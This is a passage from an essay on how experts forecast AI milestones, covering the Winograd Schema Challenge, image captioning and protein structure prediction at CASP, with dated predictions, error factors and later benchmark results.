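The only contest was held on 11 July 2016 at a large AI conference and had four contestants. The software company Nuance had offered $25,000 for near-human accuracy. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023) puts human accuracy at 92–96%. The first round used 60 ambiguous pronouns from published writing, which are easier to collect than true schemas, and the best program got 58% of them right. Random guessing between two answers would score at least that high about one time in eight. The contest never reached the second round. Most of the other entrants had given their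 programs only the facts needed for the examples already published, and these programs did no better than chance on new ones.

The prize was gone by 2018. Scores rose sharply a year later:

| Date | Test | Best new result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | 60 pronouns from published writing | 58% |
| 2018 | WNLI | no better than always giving the commonest answer |
| May 2019 | standard 273 sentences | 72.5% |
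| June 2019 | WNLI | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | standard 273 sentences | 90.1% |

WNLI turns schemas into true-or-false questions. For example, given the sentence "The councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a program must determine whether it follows that the demonstrators feared violence.

Many earlier programs tried to extract the relevant facts from a sentence and combine them with hand-written rules or web searches. A small mistake in the extraction could make the problem unsolvable. The programs of 2019 started from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned to predict missing or next words in an enormous amount of text. Such a program can answer a schema without any hand-written facts by putting each noun in the pronoun's place and choosing the version that the model rates as more probable.

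Researchers then fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples of the task. Rahman and Ng had published a set of easier, schema-like sentences in 2012, with 1,322 training examples. Six of these are nearly identical to sentences in the 273-sentence test, so researchers need to remove them before training.

The format of the questions also mattered. Vid Kocijan, who built the May 2019 system, and his colleagues found WNLI much easier after turning its true-or-false questions back into choices between nouns. In 2018, programs did no better than guessing on WNLI, even though the main ingredient of the next year's success already existed.

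The training data for the final jump came from an attempt to make the test harder. By 2019 language models were doing well on the old schemas without showing much common sense elsewhere, so Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes the method. Paid online workers wrote sentences around randomly chosen topics from how-to articles, and other workers checked that people found the answers clear. To remove problems solvable by a shallow pattern, the researchers used a language model called RoBERTa to convert each sentence into numbers, trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and repeatedly discarded sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers got right. This left 12,282 problems.

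On WinoGrande's filtered problems, the best model scored 79.1% and people scored 94%. The dataset was designed to expose shallow methods and replace the original test, but it was also very good training material for that test. A model that Sakaguchi's group fine-tuned on WinoGrande scored 90.1% on the original problems. Kocijan and colleagues also criticize WinoGrande's quality, writing that many of its problems fall far short of Levesque's conditions.

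The November 2019 result fell slightly short of the prize's 92% standard, and Lo and colleagues place human-level accuracy in the 2020s. Kocijan and colleagues, however, treat 2019 as the year the test was defeated. The choice between these dates doesn't affect any error factor, because there is no forecast date to compare them with.

### The panel of January 2017

One well-known claim about the schemas had a two-year deadline. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) recounts it in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* as part of his argument that no event will give a clear, agreed warning of human-level AI. He was in the audience for a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. During questions, he asked them to name the "least impressive accomplishment" that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the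 next two years.

After a silence, two panellists replied, more tentatively than they had spoken about the distant future. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, noted a recent result "in the 50, 60% range", and felt "quite confident" that "we will not get 80, 90%" within two years, whatever techniques people used.

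Yudkowsky took the silence as evidence that the panel had no real model of future progress. He argued that people who could rule things out decades ahead should have had easier two-year predictions ready. His challenge is fair, but the silence is weaker evidence than he suggests. He had asked, in public and without warning, for something both unimpressive and almost certainly impossible, and a careful forecaster would need a moment to think. He also mentions that Demis Hassabis was in the room, so the panellists knew that DeepMind might try to do whatever they named.

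The essay names neither the conference nor the panellist, but the panel's date can be inferred. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) lists the essay as new, and Yudkowsky wrote that the prediction had one year left. That puts the panel around the end of 2016 or the start of 2017, after the 58% result. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a panel on human-level AI on 7 January 2017, with members including Hassabis, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Oren Etzioni. Yudkowsky appears in the conference photograph. This was almost certainly the panel he described, which would make the deadline 7 January 2019.

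The claim seems to have held. What Yudkowsky called an unexpected "big breakthrough" came a few months after the panel, but it didn't reach 80%. As an example, he cited a paper that reported a score of up to 70% and could have been submitted within 44 days of the conference. The history by Kocijan and colleagues lists no higher score until May 2019. The first score above 80% came in June 2019, five months after the deadline, and the first above 90% came in November.

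Like Levy's bet on chess and Tromp's on Go, this forecast gave only an earliest date, and it was right. The panellist allowed for a rise of more than twenty points in two years, yet the forecast held by only a few months. With a three-year deadline, the same claim would have been wrong. It was a good forecast that took the pace of research seriously, but it also shows that a well-informed person can still feel quite confident a problem will remain unsolved shortly before it is solved.

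An online crowd's forecasts are a less useful record. In June 2018 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question by Anthony (2018), *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge*. The 77 forecasters settled on 88.7, close to the 90.1% reached in November 2019, but the question stayed open until May 2020, so they could look up that result before it closed. The organisers never held a second contest, and the site ruled the outcome ambiguous.

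### What passing showed

Several researchers warned early on that a program might pass without understanding anything. On 5 February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter emailed Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without addressing the problem of understanding. He liked Winograd's sentence, but thought it was one type of example among thousands, and that a prize would attract clever engineers to that type. Two months later Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Leora Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

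Other warnings followed. At a 2012 conference, Craig Boutilier asked the organisers whether passing the test would by itself convince them that a system was intelligent. In 2013 Charles Ortiz, who later helped run the contest, was among those who suggested requiring programs to explain their answers. Dan Weld argued in 2015 that people would find ways to game any narrow test, and in 2016 most contestants brought programs fitted to the published examples.

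Kocijan and colleagues write that all five were correct, and that solving the schemas "is not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". They collected these warnings after losing the argument, when people are most likely to remember who disagreed with them, so the list is weak evidence of how common such doubts were. It does show that the error about what solving the schemas would mean was avoidable, because Hofstadter and Hovy both described eight years in advance what would happen, without any new data.

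The argument wrongly assumed that if people use common sense to do a task, a machine must do it the same way. It also underestimated how much the words alone could reveal. The 2012 paper treated text statistics as counts of which words occur together, roughly what a search engine could supply. A model trained on billions of words picks up far subtler patterns.

Even a program that had learned some common sense from fine-tuning might be able to use it only for pronouns. Kocijan and colleagues give the example of a model that "knows" small objects fit into large containers when working out what "it" refers to, but can't apply this to any other question. A program that properly understood the fact could also use it to help a robot pack a box.

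The schemas also covered a narrow range of common sense. Only one involves reasoning about what someone else believes, and hardly any touch on crafts or farming. The pronoun always refers to something the text has named, unlike "they" in the everyday sentence "I went to the hospital but they sent me home". The organisers concede that a model that solves the existing schemas might well solve others, but the test couldn't show whether it would.

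In 2021, Elazar and colleagues argued that much of the apparent progress was an artefact of lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and training text that contained the relevant knowledge or answers. When they changed the task, training and scoring to correct for these problems, the models' performance dropped significantly. Stricter scoring can make a large difference. A program that ignores the word that differs between the two sentences of a pair scores 50% if each sentence is scored separately, but zero if it gets credit only for answering both correctly.

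Kocijan and colleagues find the defeat of Winograd schemas more sobering than the defeats in chess and Go. They reason that nobody had thought those games essential to intelligence, but chess researchers in the 1950s did. With both chess and Winograd schemas, experts assumed a machine would have to do the task the way people do. Unlike the chess researchers, Levesque's group had tried to prevent this mistake, with rules against every shortcut they could think of.

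### What later models changed

The critics were right about the programs of 2019, but much of their case doesn't apply to later models. As Kocijan and colleagues point out, Elazar and colleagues tested models fine-tuned for the task. *WinoWhat* (2025), which rewords WinoGrande problems, also collects newer general-purpose models' scores on the original dataset. GPT-4, given only a few examples, got 87.5%, compared with 79.1% for the best model in 2019. Within the Llama 2 family, accuracy rose from 69.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters to 80.2% for one with 70 billion. These models were trained on general text, so an ability confined to pronouns is a much less plausible explanation of their scores.

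These numbers are imperfect evidence because models may have seen the problems during training. The test answers aren't public, so researchers usually report results on the 1,267 validation problems, whose answers anyone can download. Levesque's group had said their own test would be Google-proof only until its answers went online, and the original schemas have been online for more than a decade. GPT-4 also remained several points below the 94% that people score.

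The better evidence of common sense is what the models can do outside multiple-choice tests. Kocijan and colleagues suggested replacing the schemas with broader tasks, such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it, or carrying out a new task from instructions. Language models now do both every day for a very large number of users. They can also explain why the trophy is the thing that's too big, which is what Ortiz had asked for, although a good explanation doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way. They still make mistakes that no person would, so it is reasonable to doubt that their common sense is reliable, but much harder to argue that they have none.

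The organisers also made a second, smaller meaning error when they underestimated the importance of the pass, having earlier expected too much from one. In 2022 they wrote that the ability to resolve the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards solving the larger problem reliably. That was strictly true, but the method behind the pass turned out to be a large part of how later models gained the broader abilities. Hofstadter had predicted clever tricks for one narrow type of sentence. Fine-tuning on thousands of similar problems fits that description well, but pretraining doesn't, because nobody had designed it for pronouns. In 2019, pretraining's generality was a better reason to expect wider progress than the 90% score was.

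## Describing images in words

Image captioning is the task of describing a photograph in a sentence. Understanding a photograph takes much knowledge that isn't in the photograph, just as Levesque thought resolving a pronoun took knowledge that isn't in the sentence. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) explains that captioning is much harder than naming objects because a program must also work out what the objects look like, how they relate to each other and what they are doing, then put all this into proper English. Earlier programs detected a few objects and inserted their names into sentence templates, which took a lot of hand-design and produced stiff sentences. According to Stanford Engineering, Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, called getting computers to tell stories about what they see the "Holy Grail" of computer vision.

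### What two insiders expected

On 22 October 2012 Andrej Karpathy, who would soon build one of the first captioning systems with Li, wrote a blog post about a photograph he found funny. Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”*, identifies the scene. In August 2010 an aide, Marvin Nicholson, was weighing himself in a university locker room while Barack Obama, behind him, put a toe on the scale. Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, listed what a viewer has to work out to get the joke, including:

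- Some of the people in the picture are only reflections in mirrors.
- The few white pixels under one man are a scale.
- Obama's foot is pressing on the scale, which makes it read too high.
- The man on the scale can't see this, and the number will soon confuse him.
- People worry about their weight, and the onlookers are laughing because they know what is coming.
- Presidents don't usually do this, which makes it funnier.

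In 2012, programs in the standard tests only had to label a whole picture or draw boxes around the objects in it. Karpathy compared the pixels to the tip of an iceberg and thought working out the rest from prior knowledge would be the hardest part. He couldn't see how anyone would collect data on how a weighing scale works. Some people argued that far more images, video and perhaps text, together with better training methods, would be enough. Karpathy disagreed, and suspected a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world. He concluded that "we are very, very far" but didn't name a year.

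Li did say how long she had expected the problem to take, but only afterwards. In a talk on 16 June 2025, transcribed by The Singju Post, she said that when she entered the field she had thought of describing a whole scene as a "100 year dream". She also recalled telling herself, on finishing graduate school, that she would count herself a success if she created such an algorithm before she died. She received her doctorate in 2005, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Fei-Fei Li*. She and Karpathy published their captioning papers around 2015, and she remembers almost wondering what to do with the rest of her life.

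Li's recollection is weaker evidence than a dated forecast. She was speaking twenty years later to young founders, and the story is better if the goal had once seemed impossible. A hundred years and a lifetime are also different forecasts, and a lifelong goal may express ambition more than an estimate. Still, her account fits the mood of Karpathy's post, which he wrote before anyone knew the outcome.

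### How the systems of 2014 and 2015 worked

Several groups built similar captioning systems at about the same time. Vinyals and his colleagues at Google borrowed their design from machine translation, in which one neural network turned a sentence into a list of numbers and a second network turned the numbers into a sentence in another language. The Google team replaced the first network with one that took in images. Their system produced a caption in four steps:

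1. An image network, which the team had already trained to classify photographs, turns the picture into a list of numbers.
2. A language network receives this list once, and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the first word of the caption.
3. The program picks a likely word and feeds it back in, and the language network gives probabilities for the next word.
4. This repeats until the program picks a special marker for the end of the sentence.

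In practice the program kept several promising half-finished sentences at each step and chose the best at the end. The probability of a whole caption is the product of the probabilities of its words:

p(caption | image) = p(word 1 | image) × p(word 2 | image, word 1) × …

People had written five captions for each of about 83,000 training photographs, and training adjusted the networks to make those captions as probable as possible. Nobody gave the system any facts about scales, mirrors or embarrassment. The team trained only the language network at first, then both networks together. After the joint training, the captions got more colours right, as in "a blue and yellow train". The team suggested that a network trained only to name objects may discard information about colour.

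In an announcement, Stanford Engineering called Li and Karpathy's version the first computer vision system that could tell "a basic story about an unknown image".

### The COCO competition

In spring 2015 the organisers of COCO (Common Objects in Context), a large collection of everyday photographs with captions, held a captioning competition. Automatic scores measured how closely each program's captions matched ones people had written for the same pictures. One score, BLEU, counts matching runs of words, and another, CIDEr, is similar but gives more weight to rare and informative phrases. Human judges then rated the 15 most promising entries, along with captions written by people.

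The Google system tied for first place with one from Microsoft. Vinyals and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Google's system | People |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.943 | 0.854 |
| BLEU, on runs of up to four words | 0.309 | 0.217 |
| Judges rated the caption at least as good as a person's | 27.3% | 63.8% |
| Judges took the caption for a person's | 31.7% | 67.5% |
| Average correctness, from 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 4.84 |

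By BLEU, human captions ranked 13th out of 16. This is probably because people notice different things in the same photograph and choose different words, so one person's caption often matches the others badly. A program that writes the blandest likely sentence will match someone's caption. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of datasets and algorithms, notes that automatic measures often rank generic, superficial captions highly.

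The Google system also often reused sentences from its training data, which made up 80% of its top captions in an early version and 60% after tuning. But it did more than look up a similar picture. On the development set, it got a CIDEr score of 99.8 (here on a scale a hundred times larger), compared with 36.5 for a simple nearest-neighbour method. Many of the reused sentences were also good captions. "A group of men in suits standing in a room" would accurately describe Karpathy's photograph without conveying why it is funny.

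### When was it done?

By the automatic scores, captioning was solved at a superhuman level in spring 2015. But the judges in the same competition found people's captions far better than the machines', so by their criterion the task was still open. Li counts her goal as achieved around 2015.

Explaining what is going on in a picture took longer. The earliest reasonable date for this harder goal is March 2023, when OpenAI introduced GPT-4 with a demonstration in which the model explained why a photograph was funny. The photograph showed a phone with an old-fashioned monitor plug in its charging port. The date may be later, because a developer's chosen example is weaker evidence than a test would be, and this joke takes less reasoning about other people's minds than Karpathy's does.

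The error factors below treat Li's "entire life" as fifty years from 2005, and try two guesses at what Karpathy had in mind:

| Expectation | Captioning, done in 2015 | Explaining a picture, done in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Li, 100 years | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Li, a lifetime | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Karpathy, if he meant 20 years | no forecast | 0.5 |
| Karpathy, if he meant 10 years | no forecast | 1.0 |

Changing the criterion roughly doubles Li's error factor, whereas it made little difference for chess or Go. Both of the expectations she remembered still overestimated the difficulty. Karpathy's post overestimated it only if "very, very far" meant more than about ten and a half years. It probably did, since few people would be so gloomy about a problem they expected to be solved in a decade, but we can't be sure from the post.

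His claims about method are easier to check. GPT-4 had no body and learned mainly from a very large amount of text and images, which is close to the approach he had rejected. He was right that getting suitable data would be a central problem, but he missed how much of it people had already written down, including how scales work and why someone might not want to see a high number on one.

### Visual understanding in 2026

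The best current models can discuss a photograph at length but still make visual mistakes that a child wouldn't. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, then wrote close variants of each.

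The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants of a question, those five averaged 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, even though the test also included questions on logic, arithmetic and following instructions. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. These results don't mean that models misread most pictures, because the 73% is a share of the errors and the test deliberately collects failures.

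Models score much lower on harder visual tests. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested six models on tasks such as counting the separate regions in an image. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Claude Fable 5 solved only 3.5% despite its strength in reasoning and coding. The sample is small and newer models have since come out, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

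*HumanSightBench* (November 2026) tested 21 visual abilities with 2,876 questions. The eight models tested before the newer GPT-6 Astra was added all failed the same 16% of questions in each of three runs, including 62% of the counting questions. Shared failures on that scale suggest a common weakness more than a fault in one company's model.

The test closest to Karpathy's list is *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which covers skills including reading people's intentions and lines of sight. It classifies the causes of 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 tasks. If every model tried every task, the models failed at least two thirds of the time. Errors in perception caused 53% of the failures, errors in inferring what the image only implies caused 41%, and errors in abstract reasoning caused 5%. The most common single error was missing the decisive visual cue, which in Karpathy's photograph would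 be the toe on the scale.

Karpathy expected prior knowledge to be the hard part and the pixels to be only a starting point. He seems to have had the order wrong. Models learned a great deal about physics and people from text, and they came to fail more often at reading the picture than at inference. Still, 41% is a large share for inference, and such shares depend on which tasks the test makers choose.

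Models are already better than people at some kinds of spatial judgement. In *FlowBench* (2026), people correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relations such as which object is closer, and GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2%. On questions about whether objects lie within a certain distance, people scored 71.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

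### What early captioning success foretold

Some researchers soon noticed that captioning required less than they had hoped. *VQA*, which appeared in May 2015, observed that a coarse grasp of the scene plus statistics about which words go together was enough for reasonable captions, so captioning might not be as "AI-complete" as desired. Larry Zitnick, a co-author of the paper, had good reason to think well of the competition, since LDV Capital describes him as the leader of COCO. By contrast, the organisers of the Winograd schema competition conceded that a program could pass without the intended ability, but only after programs had passed.

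Researchers then placed the same hope in visual question answering, a task proposed by Zitnick and his co-authors in which a program has to answer any question someone asks about a picture. A general description isn't enough, because the question might be about a small detail or require common sense. A survey of methods and datasets, also titled *Visual Question Answering* (2016), called the task "truly AI-complete". That label was premature too, at least for the kinds of questions researchers could collect in a dataset, because models now answer a wide range of questions about photographs but still can't count reliably.

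The COCO scores were a poor guide to later progress. Systems scored "better than people" in 2015, but general visual understanding did not follow within a year or two. The method was a much better guide. Vinyals and colleagues correctly predicted that learned systems would pull further ahead of hand-engineered ones as training sets grew. They also called captioning "just the beginning" and suggested that later systems might describe a picture in response to a user's question, which is how people use these models today.

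Li was less accurate about what would come next. Around the time Karpathy finished his captioning work, she joked that they should do the reverse and generate a picture from a sentence. He laughed and said he was out of there. Programs now do that routinely, but counting the objects in a picture, a much simpler skill, has lagged behind. To show how their system had improved, the Google team printed a photograph that the old version had captioned as one brown bear swimming and the new version as two brown bears sitting on rocks, and listed it under "Counting". Ten years later, counting had the highest shared failure rate in *HumanSightBench*.

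## Protein structure prediction

Predictions of a protein's shape are easier to mark than image captions, because a protein usually has one main shape and a laboratory can measure it. A protein starts as a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty kinds, and the chain folds into a three-dimensional structure that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from the gene, but measuring a single shape takes expensive equipment and sometimes years of work. Christian Anfinsen won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for showing that the order should be enough to determine the shape, and researchers have been trying to compute the shape from the order ever since. By the 2000s they saw this as a grand challenge of computational biology, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021).

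People often call protein structure prediction "protein folding", a name that covers two different problems. One is to predict the protein chain's final shape. The other is to explain how it gets there, including which parts move first and what shapes it passes through. A program can predict final shapes very well and still give no information about how the chain folds.

### CASP and its score

In the early 1990s researchers reported rapid progress on predicting protein shapes, but their methods didn't work nearly as well in practice. Some of the successes were probably "postdictions", made by people who already knew the answer. In 1994 John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, and several colleagues started a contest to rule this out, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has run every two years since.

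The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured, or are about to measure, but haven't published. They send out only the sequences. In 2020 research teams had three weeks to return their predictions and automatic servers had 72 hours, according to the organisers' overview of that round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). Independent assessors, who see group numbers instead of names, then compare the predictions with the laboratory results. Nobody can train a program on the answers because they are still unpublished, a protection the Winograd schemas lacked once they were online.

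The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A computer lays the predicted structure over the measured one and checks the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. It works out what percentage of these atoms are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a small atom) and averages the four percentages. If 50% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 85% within 4 and 95% within 8, then:

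GDT = (50 + 70 + 85 + 95) ÷ 4 = 75

A score of about 20 is no better than random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and 70 means the shape is accurate overall and locally. Above 80, the details also start to be correct. Laboratory measurements also contain errors, so the organisers expected even excellent predictions to average only about 90.

GDT scores rise gradually, so anyone following the contest could see how much was left to do. Forecasters can learn less from a match against a champion, because a win or a loss shows little about how close the losing side came.

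### From random guesses to 85

The hardest targets in CASP are proteins that don't resemble any protein of known shape. For the others, a program can start from a known relative and adjust it. These are the approximate scores of the best predictions for the hardest targets:

| Year | GDT |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 20 |
| 2016 | 40 |
| 2018 | just over 60 |
| 2020 | 85 |

In March 1997, after the second contest, the New York Times ran an article by George Johnson under the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". An organiser told him that the results were encouraging but "still a very long way from anything that could be useful". Later rounds brought better ways to find distant relatives of a protein, which helped mostly with targets of medium difficulty. Progress then largely stopped from 2002 to 2016. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues still highlighted improvements in their overview of the 2006 contest,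 *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (2007), but the first one they list was for proteins with a known relative to start from.

Researchers made progress by comparing versions of the same protein across species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bigger can be offset by a second mutation that makes the other smaller. The two positions therefore tend to change together across many species, and a program can use this pattern to predict which amino acids are neighbours. Researchers had considered this idea since the first contests, but until about 2010 their statistical methods couldn't distinguish direct contact from indirect links. A few years later, deep learning (neural networks with many layers) made the predictions much more accurate.

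DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with a program called AlphaFold, and won. Its lead was unusually large, although it had the best model for only about a third of the targets. Two years later, AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4 over all its targets, and other groups beat it on only four of 96.

Group 427's scores were so high that the assessors wondered whether it had cheated. At an online meeting in August 2020, one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the anonymous group was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas's group, which was helping to assess the contest, proposed a test on which cheating was impossible. The group had X-ray data on a cell-membrane protein but had failed for almost ten years to work out its structure. A sufficiently accurate prediction would supply the missing information. Group 427, which turned out to be DeepMind, sent in a prediction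 that let Lupas's group solve the structure easily.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

The program goes from sequence to shape in four steps, which *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review of smell and taste receptors, describes briefly:

1. It collects the sequences of related proteins from other species and lines them up.
2. A neural network called the Evoformer works out from this alignment how the amino acids are related in evolution and in space. It uses attention, a technique from language processing that lets a network choose which parts of its input to concentrate on.
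3. A second network, the structure module, moves the amino acids into position in three dimensions.
4. The program feeds the result back in and goes round again, three times in all.

The 2018 version used its neural network only to predict distances between amino acids, and a separate, standard procedure then searched for a shape that fitted those distances. DeepMind trained all the steps of AlphaFold 2 together, using errors in the final shape to adjust every earlier step.

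### What insiders expected

In 1951 Linus Pauling and Robert Corey worked out the regular coils and sheets that many proteins contain, and researchers came to expect that geometry and model-building would reveal the rules of protein structure, as they had for DNA. That expectation ended when the first protein shapes measured in laboratories turned out to be surprisingly irregular. The first CASP similarly ended the excitement of the early 1990s. Insiders had underestimated the difficulty both times, but they hadn't predicted dates, so nobody can compute an error factor for either mistake.

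The most useful dated forecast is by Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had competed in the 2018 contest with his own program. In a blog post that December, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018), he wrote that if the recent trend continued, the field might reach an average GDT of about 85 "in two CASPs, i.e. four years". He thought people could then call the problem solved as far as the overall shape was concerned. But he saw no real reason to believe the trend would continue without new ideas. The field reached that score in two years, for an error factor of 0.5.

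AlQuraishi expected the fine details to take much longer, but he said so only afterwards. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he recalled thinking in 2018 that it would take another ten years for most targets to score above 90. That also took two years, a factor of 0.2. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) reported the same ten-year expectation. Like Li's hundred years, this is a recollection, but it is more credible because it makes him look worse than the 2018 post does. When people on Twitter praised the post as a correct prediction, he replied that he "most certainly had not" got it right.

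His reasons for caution were sensible. Laboratories weren't producing new structures at an increasing rate, so waiting for more data wouldn't help, and the arrival of DeepMind's engineering in the field couldn't be repeated. He suspected that his colleagues had gone home from the 2018 meeting "a bit too optimistic". Some of them may have been better forecasters than he was, but we can't credit them without a written forecast that included a date. He also had firsthand experience with one of the main ingredients of AlphaFold 2, because his own program was among the first to train all the steps together. It did badly in 2018, partly because it used much less information about related proteins.

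Trend lines did better for chess and Go, but a forecaster in 2018 could not have told from the scores alone which trend to extend for protein structure prediction. The best scores on hard targets had risen by about 20 points between 2016 and 2018. Another 20 points would have meant slightly more than 80 in 2020, close to the actual 85. But that line rests on only two points, and a line through the fourteen years before 2016 would have shown almost no progress.

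Most of the other evidence is surprise expressed after the event. Lupas and colleagues say that nobody was prepared for AlphaFold 2, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues call its scores astonishing. They also recall that during the years of little progress some people wondered whether a solution would ever come. The surprise suggests that insiders had expected a longer wait, but it doesn't give a predicted date to check, and the earlier doubts weren't forecasts either.

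In 2008 the organisers added a category for refining rough models because they believed detailed physics would be essential for getting every atom right. In 2021 they wrote that the deep learning results suggested this was incorrect. AlQuraishi also said that in 2018 he might have called such accuracy impossible without simulating the physics. Karpathy made a similar mistake about photographs when he suspected that a computer would need a body to understand them, and in both cases insiders assumed the method they understood was the only one that would work.

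### What "solved" covered

On 30 November 2020 the organisers announced the result. In CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), Andriy Kryshtafovych said that the problem "has been largely solved for single proteins". Moult was a little more guarded in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, saying it was solved "in some sense". DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) announced, without qualification, "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". About two thirds of the targets had scored above 90, a level at which the differences between predicted and measured structures are no larger than expected from measurement error.

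The organisers later wrote that the 2018 scores showed the problem was already solved "as classically defined" for most targets, since the overall fold was usually right. Here too, a looser criterion gives an earlier date. Hardly anyone saw it that way in 2018. AlQuraishi wrote "We are not there yet", and *AlphaFold*, a post about the contest written for players of the protein-folding game Foldit, called the problem "still far from" solved.

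Some critics objected that AlphaFold 2 needs related sequences as well as the protein's own, and that a real solution would bring understanding of how proteins fold. Lupas and colleagues dismissed both objections as semantics, arguing that a biologist who wants to know a protein's shape doesn't care how the program found it. That fairly answers the first objection, because databases of related sequences are freely available. The second is stronger. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* points out that nobody can yet accurately predict the path by which a protein folds, and that misfolding plays a part in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. AlQuraishi agreed that this problem was still wide open, and said solving it might take five years or a hundred.

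He defended the word "solved" by distinguishing engineering problems, where experts know what pieces they need and only have to put in the work, from scientific problems, where they don't know whether any route leads to the answer. He argued that AlphaFold 2 had turned most of what remained into engineering, including predicting the structures of groups of proteins that bind together. He saw proteins that switch between several shapes as a possible exception, and the path a protein takes as it folds as a definite one.

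There is little reason to think the judges were generous. They didn't know whose predictions they were scoring, and AlQuraishi noted that the people whose research AlphaFold 2 had made partly obsolete were the most unanimous about its importance. DeepMind and CASP have since grown closer. In July 2025 a forum user, boboviz (2025), passed on a report by the news site STAT that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to keep CASP running for about a year. John Jumper, who presented AlphaFold 2 for DeepMind in 2020, now sits on the contest's scientific advisory board, according to CASP (2026). Neither the reported gift nor Jumper's role casts doubt on the 2020 verdict, and assessors still can't compete in the parts of the contest they judge.

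### Results since 2020

The verdict has held up for single proteins. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 2024 contest in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. They found almost no improvement over 2022, and think that most predictions are now as close to the measured shape as measurement errors allow. For three targets, the predictions helped an assessor suggest corrections to the laboratory's structure. The remaining failures are mostly large proteins. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* also warns scientists to be careful with predictions for truly novel proteins and for the effects of single mutations.

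AlQuraishi's claim about engineering held up at first. Most proteins work bound together in complexes, and in 2022 the accuracy of predicted complexes jumped after researchers adapted AlphaFold's methods to them. Progress then slowed, and in 2024 even the leading teams predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Antibodies bound to their targets are especially hard to predict, probably because the two haven't evolved together and so lack matching mutations.

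Proteins with several shapes were as hard to predict as he had feared. The 2024 contest had ten targets with more than one distinct shape, including some that weren't proteins. The assessors counted five partial successes, only one of which included an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape.

Predictions were even worse for RNA, which is also a chain molecule that folds. Deep learning did no better than older methods in 2024, and almost every prediction was poor unless a related structure was already known. The organisers think the most likely reason is a shortage of examples, since the public database added only 116 RNA-only structures that year. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures measured over decades at a cost of billions of dollars. Its success is therefore a poor guide to how fast the same methods will work on molecules with few measured structures.

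In November 2025 the organisers wrote that there were "strong grounds for expecting" further progress soon, some of it by the next contest, whose results came out on 30 November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's program runs several prediction engines side by side and picks the best candidate. But a ranking can't show whether the winners' predictions were any closer to the measured shapes than those in earlier contests.

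Average scores may not show whether programs have improved, because CASP's organisers have made the test harder. In their request for new targets, they say that, as a rule of thumb, a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, can already model it well. Scores could therefore fall while the programs improve. The fairest comparison would be to run an old program on the new targets and measure how far the new programs beat it.

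### Shapes and drugs

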